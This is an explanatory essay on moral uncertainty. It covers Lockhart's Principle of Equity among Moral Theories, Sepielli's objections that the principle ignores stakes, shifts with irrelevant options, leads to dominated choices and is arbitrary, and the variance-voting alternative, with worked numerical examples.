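# Sepielli's critique of Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories

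## The problem of comparing moral theories and Lockhart's answer of 2000

The Principle of Equity among Moral Theories (PEMT), which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), is a rule for deciding what to do when one does not know which moral theory is true. A person who follows it assumes that, in any given choice, the best option has the same value under every moral theory they find credible, and so does the worst. In 2013 Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argued that the principle is arbitrary and leads to wrong and inconsistent verdicts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord addressed the charge of arbitrariness in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) and proposed a replacement called variance voting.

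### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem behind the principle with an ordinary choice. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that will protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows everything about what the money would do, she may still not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

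Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and describe it with two quantities. Alice's *credence* in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1. The *choiceworthiness* of an option is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given theory. Lockhart calls this its "degree of moral rightness".

MacAskill and colleagues argue that a person can reasonably have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. One objection is that basic moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so the theory is either certain to be true or certain to be false. They reply that whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. Such a credence measures the person's own ignorance, and people are just as ignorant about ethics.

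The simplest way to act on one's credences is to pick the most probable theory and follow it. Lockhart named this approach My Favorite Theory, and Edward Gracely had defended it in 1996. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* shows what is wrong with it. Someone has a 49% credence that animals of a certain species have moral standing, and can do something that would benefit a human very slightly but harm those animals massively. According to the most probable theory, they should go ahead, but it seems reckless to disregard a 49% chance of doing something terrible.

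We don't reason that way about ordinary risks. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. The money would almost certainly be wasted, but obviously we should build the device.

Decision theorists standardly weigh probabilities against stakes by taking an expectation. Lockhart, Sepielli, MacAskill and several others carry the method over to morality. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is its choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplied by the credence in that theory and summed:

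EC(A) = C(T₁) · CW₁(A) + C(T₂) · CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the person's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

Sometimes every theory rejects that option. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with 50 units of welfare, half that of a healthy person. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers completely and has 100. If Susan splits the drug, each patient ends up with 49. Susan is sure that morality is a matter of adding up welfare, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Treating these welfare figures as choiceworthiness gives the following sums.

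| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, but it is still the sensible choice because each of the other options has an even chance of being gravely wrong. My Favorite Theory cannot recommend splitting the drug, whichever view she thinks is more likely.

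### The missing unit

Susan can calculate the sum because both of her hypotheses count Anne's welfare in the same way and so share a unit. Many pairs of moral theories have no common unit.

The difficulty lies in where the numbers come from. Suppose a theory ranks all options, including gambles, and the ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are standard conditions of consistency on choices under risk. One can then derive numbers from the ranking, because the relative size of two gaps shows in the odds at which a gamble becomes exactly as choiceworthy as a sure thing. The result is an *interval scale*. On such a scale it means something to call the gap between A and B three times the gap between C and D. The zero point and the unit, however, are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the function CW represents a theory, then so does

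CW′ = k · CW + c, for any k > 0 and any c.

Adding the constant c to one theory's numbers changes the expected choiceworthiness of every option by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Multiplying those numbers by the factor k can change the order. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case with two options, going up and going down. On T₁, going up has a value of 5 and going down a value of 4. On T₂, going up has a value of 1 and going down a value of 4. With credences of 0.51 in T₁ and 0.49 in T₂, going up has an expected value of 3.04 and going down has 4. Going down wins, apparently because T₂ has three units at stake and T₁ only one.

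Multiplying T₁'s numbers by ten gives going up a value of 50 and going down a value of 40, which is the same theory in smaller units. Going up now has the higher expected value, 25.99 against 22.36. The larger stakes on T₂ came from an arbitrary choice of units. Gustafsson compares these units to currencies, because believing to some degree in two theories does not commit a person to any particular exchange rate between them.

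The theories themselves may not supply a rate for comparing them. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the mean wellbeing of the people in them, implies that it is wrong to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, while total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, implies that it is wrong not to. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, ask which of these wrongs is greater, and nothing in either theory supplies an answer. Gustafsson points out that the natural-looking step of equating one unit of average wellbeing with one unit of total wellbeing would make average utilitarianism count for almost nothing in most choices.

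A more promising way to compare two theories is to find something on which they agree. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, agree with utilitarians that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues show why saving one life still can't serve as the common measure. Suppose prioritarian value is the square root of the years a person lives, and a drug gives someone nine more years.

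The exchange rate between prioritarian and utilitarian units depends on whose life one uses to set it. For a person who has already lived 16 years, the utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian ones. For a person who has lived 64 years, the utilitarian gain is again 9, but the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

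Examples like these don't prove that no two theories can ever be compared, and Susan's hypotheses can be. But when theories can't be compared, we can't calculate an action's expected choiceworthiness across them. Gracely and some others think this problem can't be solved and give up on expected choiceworthiness altogether.

### The principle

Lockhart supplied the missing unit with a rule, PEMT, which applies to one situation at a time. The maximum degrees of moral rightness that competing theories assign to the actions open to the agent "should be considered equal" across the theories. So should the minimum degrees, unless a theory ranks all the possible actions as equally right. In that case, every action counts as maximally right according to that theory.

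In numbers, one can set each theory's maximum to 1 and its minimum to 0, and rescale everything in between:

normalized value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the theory's lowest and highest values among the options available in that situation. If every value v becomes k·v + c, where k and c are the arbitrary constants, c cancels within both the numerator and the denominator, and k then cancels between them. A theory therefore has the same normalized values whichever of its numerical representations one starts from.

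Lockhart needed the exception because when a theory is indifferent between all the options, its maximum equals its minimum and the formula would require dividing by zero. Under the exception, each option gets a 1 from that theory, which adds the same amount to every total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that it makes no difference how one normalizes such theories. They also note that economists know Lockhart's normalization as the "zero-one" rule, a way of putting different people's utilities on one scale.

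MacAskill and colleagues apply the principle to an example in which an agent has a credence of 50% in each of two theories. The expected values below follow from their figures.

| Option | T₁ | T₂ | Expected value at face value | T₁ normalized | T₂ normalized | Expected value under PEMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

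If the numbers are taken at face value, C comes out just ahead of B, although C is the worst option on T₁. T₁ has little influence because its values only go up to 10, while T₂'s go up to 100. But the agent could equally have written T₂'s values as 0, 9 and 10. Once both theories are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B comes out well ahead, because it is only a tenth of the range below the best option on each theory, whereas A and C are each the whole range below it on one of them.

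MacAskill and colleagues liken PEMT to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Theories correspond to voters, options to candidates, and the credence in a theory to its number of votes. However, range voting lets a voter give every candidate a 4 or a 5, whereas PEMT stretches each theory's scores over the whole scale unless the theory is indifferent between the options.

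The principle produces a compromise only when one of the agent's options is a compromise. With just two options, any theory that prefers one of them assigns it a 1 and the other a 0. An option's expected value then depends only on how likely it is to be the better of the two. In Gustafsson's case, going up gets 0.51 and going down gets 0.49, whatever values the two theories originally assigned. Under PEMT, the person with a 49% credence in the moral standing of the animals should likewise take the slight benefit for the human being, which is the same verdict that made My Favorite Theory look reckless.

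### Lockhart's book and the two readings of his principle

PEMT was part of Lockhart's larger effort to adapt decision theory to moral uncertainty and apply the result to practical questions. Catholic theologians had argued over similar issues from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, but twenty years after Lockhart, MacAskill and colleagues described their book as only the second modern one on the subject.

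Weatherson (2002), reviewing Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, says the book's main principle is that we should do what we are most confident is morally permissible. Lockhart develops it through case studies, including abortion, patient confidentiality and charitable giving. Not having an abortion is almost certainly permissible in most cases, so a woman with any doubt about the procedure should decline it, and Lockhart accepts this implication. He resists the parallel argument for giving large sums to charity. His principle does not require such giving of people who think it probable enough that it would seriously wrong themselves and those closest to them.

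Lockhart amends the principle. If rightness comes in degrees, we should maximize expected rightness instead of the probability of acting permissibly. This amendment requires a common unit, and hence PEMT. Where we can't work out which action maximizes expected rightness, we should choose the one most likely to do so. Lockhart also says we should assess whole courses of action rather than single acts. He hoped that people who disagree about what is right could still agree on what to do, so that applied ethicists could give useful advice without first resolving the old disputes.

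Weatherson doubts that anyone is bound by a principle of this sort. He imagines Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend when a stranger on the subway convinces her that she ought to visit the neediest patient instead. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. If her new belief is false, Weatherson sees nothing to criticize in what she did. His doubt applies to all hedging between moral views, whether or not the views have a common unit.

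Those who accept the enterprise can still read Lockhart's PEMT in two ways. It could be a claim that the gap between best and worst on T₁ is in fact as large as the gap on T₂, or it could be a rule for making decisions when the theories cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues find the text ambiguous and adopt the second reading because Lockhart writes of what "should be considered" equal, not of what is equal.

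If the Principle of Equity is a claim about how moral theories compare, it is false if, in some situation, the stakes are actually higher according to one theory than another. If it is a rule for theories that cannot be compared, no such fact could refute it, but it needs a reason for equalizing the theories' best and worst values rather than some other feature. Lockhart argued that the principle is fair because it gives no theory an advantage over its rivals, much as an election counts every qualified voter's ballot equally.

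## Sepielli's objections to equalizing theories in each situation, 2006 to 2013

In a passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, Lockhart himself stated a drawback of his analogy with elections, which count votes equally "regardless of any actual differences in preference intensity among the voters". PEMT likewise ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Sepielli objected to this in his *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006), written for *Ethics*. He found the book convincing on the whole, but thought it implausible to treat theories equally when different amounts of rightness are at stake on them.

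In the review, Sepielli also asks how Lockhart's framework could represent some familiar theories. Some recognize supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. If the heroic act gets a 1, an ordinary act that breaches no duty has to get less, as though there were something wrong with it. Other theories give one consideration lexical priority over another, so no amount of the lesser can outweigh any amount of the greater. Such a ranking is hard to express with ordinary numbers between 0 and 1.

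Two years later Sepielli devoted a paper to PEMT, *Moral Uncertainty and the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories* (2008), written for the tenth conference of the International Society for Utilitarian Studies. In a 2013 article with the same title, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Sepielli argues that PEMT makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else the agent could do, that it assigns values inconsistently, that it can lead to a course of action that is worse than some alternative according to every theory, and that it is arbitrary.

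### Unequal stakes

Suppose Susan, the doctor who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, could use her drug either to relieve Anne's headache, a gain of 1 unit of welfare, or to save Charlotte's life, a gain of 100. Susan thinks there is a 60% chance that Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing.

Susan's two hypotheses share a unit, so we can calculate expected choiceworthiness without PEMT. Treating Anne has an expected choiceworthiness of 1, and treating Charlotte has 0.4 × 100 = 40. Under PEMT, treating Anne gets 0.6 and treating Charlotte gets 0.4, so Susan should treat Anne's headache. Raising Charlotte's gain from 100 to a million would not change this result, because with two options PEMT always favors the one that is better according to the more probable hypothesis.

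Susan's case refutes PEMT as a claim about how theories compare in general, but not as a rule used only for theories that can't be compared.

### The effect of a third option

The next objection doesn't depend on knowing the true stakes. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in T₁ and 0.4 in T₂, and must choose between A and B. A is better by 10 on T₁, and B is better by 10 on T₂. A third option, C, then becomes available.

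| Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ | PEMT total with A and B only | PEMT total with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| C | −90 | 5 | – | 0.2 |

The person should choose A if C is unavailable, but B if C is available. Adding C lowers the minimum on T₁ from 0 to −90, which widens the range from 10 to 100. The gap between A and B on T₁ was the whole range and is now a tenth of it. The range on T₂ is still 10, because C falls between A and B there.

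C is worse than B on both theories, so nobody has a reason to choose it. Yet adding C settles the choice between A and B and changes how the theories compare. At first, 10 units on T₁ counted for as much as 10 units on T₂. Once C is available, the A–B gap on T₂ counts for ten times the A–B gap on T₁, although neither theory values A or B any differently. If PEMT describes how theories really compare, these two comparisons contradict each other.

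The problem matters more because options like C are common. A person deciding whether to keep a lunch date or help a neighbour move house, for example, could also burn the house down. Counting that as an option can widen the range on one theory much more than on another, and so change the decision about lunch. To exclude it, Lockhart needs a rule, and that rule will sometimes determine what the person should do.

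### Accepting a loss on every theory

In the third objection, the damage builds up over several choices. Suppose a person has a credence of one third in each of three theories and receives three separate offers. Refusing an offer changes nothing and has a value of 0. Accepting has the following effects.

| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ | PEMT total for accepting | PEMT total for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
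| Offer 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Offer 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Offer 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | | |

PEMT favours accepting each offer considered by itself, since accepting is better on two of the three theories and the size of the loss on the third makes no difference. But accepting all three offers is worse by 1 on every theory than refusing all three. Philosophers say that refusing all three *dominates* accepting all three.

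Tarsney explains in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that the trouble arises because PEMT compares the same pair of theories differently in different situations. In Offer 1, a loss of 3 on T₁ counts as much as a gain of 1 on T₂. In Offer 2, a loss of 3 on T₂ counts as much as a gain of 1 on T₁.

A fixed exchange rate prevents this. If one unit counts the same on each theory, each offer has an expected value of (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and the person refuses all three. Other rates would lead them to accept one offer, or even two, but none would lead them to accept all three. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of one unit on each theory, with the credences already multiplied in. Accepting every offer requires

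w₂ + w₃ > 3w₁, w₁ + w₃ > 3w₂, and w₁ + w₂ > 3w₃.

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) > 3(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which is impossible when the weights are positive. This holds for any rate that stays the same, even one that is neither true nor sensible.

The example needs three theories. With two theories, unequal credences and two options at a time, PEMT always follows the same theory, so the person can't end up worse off according to that theory.

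Lockhart has a possible defence, because he thinks we should assess whole courses of action rather than single acts. The person can accept or refuse each of the three offers, which makes eight courses. On each theory, the best course is to accept only the two offers that bring a gain, for a total of 2, and the worst is to accept only the one that brings a loss, for a total of −3. When PEMT is normalized over that range, refusing everything scores 0.6, accepting one offer about 0.53, accepting two about 0.47 and accepting all three 0.4, so PEMT now recommends refusing everything.

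The defence works only if the person knows which offers are coming and sticks to the plan. If they apply PEMT to Offer 3 when it arrives, accepting it still wins by 2/3 to 1/3, whatever they did about the earlier offers. Someone who foresees that they will accept Offer 3 anyway has just as much reason to accept Offer 2, and by the same reasoning Offer 1, so they end up with the same loss.

### Equalizing over all conceivable options

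Sepielli considered a repair called the Conceivability PEMT, which equates the best and worst conceivable options across theories, rather than the best and worst options in each situation. MacAskill and colleagues, borrowing terms from the economist Amartya Sen, call rules of this type *broad*, and call rules that depend only on the options in the situation at hand, such as Lockhart's, *narrow*.

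Suppose the conceivable values on T₁ and T₂ in the example with A, B and C both run from −1000 to 1000. A gap of 10 is then 10/2000, or 0.005, on either theory. A gets 0.503 and B gets 0.502 whether or not C is available, so the repair keeps their order from changing. The margin is small because the scale is long.

The same fixed scale deals with the three offers because it amounts to a fixed exchange rate. It also lets the stakes vary, since a choice between catastrophes covers much more of the scale than a choice between trifles.

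Tarsney reports that Sepielli proposed this version without endorsing it and noted that it can't compare theories that have no maximum or minimum value. That rules out most forms of consequentialism. On total utilitarianism, for example, adding a happy person always makes the world better, and adding a life not worth living always makes it worse, so there is no best or worst conceivable outcome and the formula has no range to divide by.

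Treating the range as merely very large doesn't help. If total utilitarianism had a range of R, a gap of 10 would have a normalized size of 10/R, which shrinks towards zero as R grows. Any theory with a finite range would then settle almost every ordinary choice, however little credence the person had in it.

Narrow PEMT runs into this difficulty less often, because any finite list of options includes a best and a worst. But it also fails when there are infinitely many options, each better than the last. MacAskill and colleagues see variance voting's ability to normalize many unbounded theories as an advantage.

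Sepielli's 2013 article ends without a solution to the problem of comparing value across moral theories. In 2009 he had proposed finding some options on which two theories agree about the relative sizes of the differences in value, and treating those differences as equal across the theories. As Tarsney recounts, the proposal failed because two theories can agree in this way about several sets of options that imply different rates for converting one theory's values into the other's. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, for example, agree about several such sets in cases of saving lives. Sepielli gave up the proposal in 2010.

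### The reply from incomparability

MacAskill and colleagues agree that most of these problems come from normalizing within each situation. But they think the objections from stakes and inconsistency lose their force if PEMT, or variance voting in its place, is only a way of deciding between theories that can't be compared. There are no true stakes between such theories to misstate. The different exchange rates in the example with A, B and C don't contradict each other either, because they are by-products of a decision procedure rather than claims about how the theories compare.

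This answers the charge of inconsistency, at least if inconsistency means asserting incompatible things. It answers the objection about stakes less well, because stakes also vary between choices within a single theory. From an interval scale for T₁ alone, we can tell that one choice matters a hundred times as much as another, but Narrow PEMT discards that information.

Suppose a person has equal credence in T₁ and T₂ and faces two choices. In the first, following T₁ gains 1 unit on T₁, while following T₂ gains 100 on T₂. In the second, following T₁ gains 100 on T₁, while following T₂ gains 1 on T₂. The sensible course is to follow T₂ in the first choice and T₁ in the second, which gains 100 on each theory. The reverse gains only 1 on each. Narrow PEMT gives a tie in both choices, so it permits either course, even though one is far better than the other on both theories. We can see this mistake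 by comparing values only within each theory.

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli later gave a different explanation for most of PEMT's difficulties. He calls PEMT an *exogenous* solution because it imposes a comparison on theories from outside instead of finding one in the theories themselves. What we ought to do then depends partly on which method we happen to pick, and he thinks that choice should be irrelevant.

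Sepielli's diagnosis fits Susan's case better than the diagnosis in *Moral Uncertainty* does. If counting chimpanzees doubles the range of conceivable value, the Conceivability PEMT makes a unit of Anne's welfare count half as much on that hypothesis, although both hypotheses value her welfare in the same way. Equalizing more broadly doesn't fix this. The diagnosis in *Moral Uncertainty* fits the three offers better, because the loss there comes from the rate changing between choices, and any fixed rate would prevent it, even one imposed from outside.

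### Narrow and broad accounts

MacAskill and colleagues have more trouble with *Contraction Consistency*, the condition that the best options should not change when other options are removed. The example with A, B and C violates this condition because B is best when all three are available, but A is best when C is removed.

Their own example concerns Jason, a manager with three applicants for a job. A is a single mother with no other job options, B is the best qualified, and C is a young Black man from a poor background who could find work elsewhere. Jason has a 30% credence in a form of virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist view that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B.

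The Borda Rule, which scores each option by how many others a theory ranks below it, selects C. PEMT also selects C if each view places its middle applicant halfway between the other two, with C getting 0.55, A 0.5 and B 0.45. If A is no longer available, Jason should hire B, because views with a combined credence of 60% rank B above C.

One objection to this in real elections is that it invites tactical voting. By pretending to rank B first, supporters of the virtue theory could get their second choice instead of their last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that theories aren't agents and can't hide their rankings. Jason would only be deceiving himself if he misrepresented a theory he believes in.

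Their positive case for narrow accounts has two parts, one of which concerns theories that leave some options incomparable. Even a small credence in such a theory could leave many gaps in the person's overall ranking, and they think narrow accounts offer a principled way to limit this problem.

The other part is practical. To use a broad account, we would have to know where an option stands among all possible options, and it's hard to see how anyone could. We can at least roughly list the options open to us now, which is a real advantage. But the burning house example suggests that this is harder than it sounds, at least for a rule like PEMT that depends on the best and worst options.

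They prefer narrow accounts only tentatively, and they say that someone who finds it a compelling objection that these accounts violate Contraction Consistency could reasonably choose a broad one.

None of this removes the objection from dominated courses. Accepting all three offers is worse than refusing them on each of T₁, T₂ and T₃. Each of these comparisons is made within a single theory, so it holds whether or not the theories can be compared with one another. Narrow variance voting faces the same objection. When there are only two options, giving theories the same variance also gives them the same gap between the options, so it too favours accepting each offer. Gustafsson has since pressed a sequential argument of this kind against both variance normalization and My Favorite Theory.

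MacAskill and colleagues come closest to the objection when they discuss *money pumps*. In a money pump, a person chooses B over A, then C over B, and finally a strictly worse version of A over C. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that money-pump arguments work and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that people whose preferences form a cycle across different choices cannot be exploited.

The person's preferences over the three offers also form a cycle. Under PEMT, they prefer accepting one offer to none, two to one, and three to two, but would prefer none to three if they faced that choice directly. They never face it, because the offers arrive one at a time, perhaps years apart and from people who have no wish to exploit anyone. A defender of narrow accounts would have to explain why the person should turn down at least one offer. Foreseeing the other offers isn't enough to give them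 a reason, as the case of Offer 3 showed, and applying a narrow rule to each choice in turn doesn't give them one either.

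## The charge of arbitrariness and the variance reply, 2013 to 2020

The Conceivability PEMT avoids the shifting rankings and dominated courses, but it still faces what Sepielli calls "perhaps the most telling" objection, that the principle is arbitrary. Even if we should equalize theories somehow, why equalize their maximum and minimum values rather than, say, their maximum and mean?

The choice can determine what a person should do. Take four options and two theories.

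| Option | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 10 |
| X, Y and Z | 10 | 0 |

Both theories have a range of 10, so under PEMT the person should choose W if T₂ is the more probable theory. We could instead equalize the gap between maximum and mean. The mean is 7.5 on T₁ and 2.5 on T₂, so the gap is 2.5 on T₁ and 7.5 on T₂. To make the gaps equal, we have to triple T₁'s values relative to T₂'s, and W is then best only if the person's credence in T₂ is above 0.75. If we equalize the gap between mean and minimum, we have to triple T₂'s values relative to T₁'s, and W is then best if the person's credence in T₂ is above 0.25.

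Amartya Sen had raised the same difficulty about people in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He argued that the zero-one rule, the economists' counterpart of PEMT, might be called fair to everyone, but that other rules are just as symmetrical. One such rule gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and makes the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that this rule gives everyone the same gap between mean and minimum utility if everyone faces the same number of alternatives.

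### Fairness and equal say

Lockhart expected people to suspect that he had devised PEMT ad hoc to save the idea of moral hedging. He used an analogy with elections to defend it as a principle of "fair competition among moral theories". But someone who equalized theories' maximum and mean values instead could make the same claim. Sepielli also doubts that fairness is relevant. As MacAskill and colleagues put his point, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Having too little credence in Kantianism may be unfair to it in some sense, but it is not an injustice if Kantianism has little effect on a decision because the choice matters little on that theory.

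MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection to PEMT when it is read as a claim about how theories compare. They also agree that Lockhart gave no good reason for preferring his rule to its rivals. But they keep the analogy with voting for theories that can't be compared. Their requirement, which they call *equal say*, is that across a wide variety of decisions, a theory's influence should depend only on the person's credence in it.

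Average and total utilitarianism show how a rule for comparing theories can fail to give them equal influence. Equating their units, which Gustafsson warned against, makes an extra unit of wellbeing count equally on both theories in a world with one inhabitant, and it leaves average utilitarianism with almost no influence. If we instead make the extra unit count equally in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the bias is reversed. In a world of eight billion, an extra unit for one person then counts for about 10⁹⁰ times as much on average utilitarianism as on total utilitarianism, so average utilitarianism settles nearly everything.

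Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this neutrality without supposing that we owe anything to theories. They argue that a good decision rule should not generally recommend actions that are very bad according to a moral theory the person is very confident in, whichever theory that is. They imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the remaining credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views put the same value on a life, as it would be natural to assume, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

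That argument proves more than the book needs. In this example the theories do seem comparable, and the natural comparison between them causes the problem. The paper therefore leaves open whether we should sometimes rescale theories even when we know how they compare, whereas the book gives theories equal say only when no comparison is available.

PEMT can itself violate equal say. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong and a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. On this form of utilitarianism, nothing is better than saving ten billion lives or worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. If we equalize the two theories' best and worst conceivable options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten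 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one.

Suppose there are four people in Sophie's family, and that a life of agony is as bad as saving a life is good. The utilitarian scale then covers 20 billion lives, and saving four takes up one five-billionth of it (2 × 10⁻¹⁰). Lying takes up the whole absolutist scale. Sophie should therefore tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

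The case counts against the Conceivability PEMT, but not against Lockhart's own version. If Sophie's only options are to lie or to tell the truth, normalizing over those two gives lying 0.99 and telling the truth 0.01, so she should lie. MacAskill and colleagues say they are comparing the broad forms of the rules here, although they prefer narrow ones.

### Variance voting

The difficulty with the range is that it depends on two options and ignores how a theory values the rest. Variance takes them all into account. It is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, and its square root is the *standard deviation*. Variance voting rescales each theory so that its standard deviation is 1:

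z = (CW − mean) / standard deviation

The person then chooses the option with the highest expected z. If a theory assigns all options the same value, its standard deviation is zero and we leave its values as they are.

In one case where the two rules disagree, the person has a credence of 0.45 in T₁ and 0.55 in T₂, and all six options have equal weight.

| Option | T₁ | T₂ | PEMT total | z on T₁ | z on T₂ | Variance voting total |
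|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | −1.73 | −0.50 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | −1 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| E, F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.275 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |

PEMT selects A or B, and variance voting selects D. Both theories have a mean of 0.5, but T₁ puts every option at the top or bottom of its scale, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5. T₂ puts four of the six options exactly at the mean, so its standard deviation is 0.29. Variance voting therefore stretches T₂ by a factor of 1.73 relative to T₁. D then becomes the best option once the credence in T₂ passes about 0.54, while under PEMT that credence must exceed two thirds.

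I would not call D the obvious answer.

It is among the worst options on T₁, while A is among the best on T₁ and middling on T₂, so A looks like the natural compromise. Equal say is a requirement about how much influence a theory has, and it doesn't guarantee that the person will choose a compromise.

Variance voting treats mirror-image theories alike. In the case of W, X, Y and Z, T₂ is T₁ turned upside down, and it's hard to see why either should count three times as much as the other. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues reject the rules that use the mean and one extreme. T₁ and T₂ have the same variance, so variance voting, like PEMT, ranks W best if T₂ is more probable.

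### Distance from indifference

Verdicts on cases can't show that variance is better than every other measure of spread. The first general argument for variance appeared a year after Sepielli's article, in MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which drew on results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The argument starts from a theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy. Such a theory never affects a decision, so we can measure another theory's influence by how far the values it assigns are from all being equal.

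To make "how far" precise, treat a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The points whose coordinates are all equal form a straight line. The nearest point on that line to (v₁, …, vₙ) is the one whose coordinates all equal the mean, m, and the distance to it is

√[(v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²] = √n × standard deviation.

For example, a theory that gives two options the values −4 and 1 has a mean of −1.5. Each value is 2.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.5 and the distance is √2 × 2.5, or about 3.54. All the theories assign values to the same n options, so the factor √n is the same for each, and equal distance means equal variance.

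The argument assumes that there are finitely many options, that they all have the same weight, and that distance is straight-line distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that its conclusion depends on the last assumption. If we add up the differences along each coordinate, equal distance means an equal average deviation from the median. If we count only the largest difference along any coordinate, the distance is half the range, so equal distance means equal range and the argument supports PEMT.

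They prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that this may be a matter of mathematical taste. MacAskill had likewise found no decisive reason to prefer it to taxicab distance. The book gives only the straight-line version and calls it demonstrably false that PEMT is the best way to give theories equal say. The distance argument can't support so strong a claim.

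### Voting power

The second argument uses *voting power*, the chance that a person's vote decides an election if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Since theories have different credences, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when a person adds a very small credence, p, to one theory.

Suppose B is slightly ahead of A on the person's other credences, but A is better than B by some gap on the added theory. Adding the theory with credence p raises A relative to B by about p × gap. A overtakes B only if B's lead was smaller than that, and the chance of this is proportional to p × gap. So if equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, we should equalize the average gap between pairs of options across theories, which differs from equalizing variance.

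But on any theory, some decisions matter more than others. On utilitarianism, preventing a million deaths matters far more than preventing a pinprick. So the authors multiply the chance of changing the decision by the amount gained when it changes. That amount is also the gap, so the product is proportional to the gap squared. For n options, the squared gaps between all pairs add up to n² times the variance. In the six-option case, they add up to 9 on T₁ and 3 on T₂, and the variances, 0.25 and 0.083, are in the same ratio.

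To compare gains across theories, we already need a common scale. "Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons" requires that the same scale be used to measure the gains and to make the decisions, and proves that only variance normalization meets this condition while giving every theory the same expected gain.

The proof needs several assumptions about the person's initial ignorance:

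- The probabilities of different overall valuations vary smoothly, and no region of possible valuations has zero probability density except for a negligible set.
- Swapping the labels of the options makes no difference to those probabilities.
- Whether one option is available is independent of which others are.
- The effects of adding a small credence have a finite average over the situations the person might face.

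The second assumption is the most questionable. Nearly all credible moral theories rank a small kindness above gratuitous torture, so a close contest between those two is much less likely than one between a restaurant meal and a donation. Accounting for this would give some squared gaps more weight than others, and the weighted sum would no longer be proportional to the variance. The authors would presumably answer that the assumption is meant to express ignorance, just as the usual definition of voting power leaves out what we know about how people vote.

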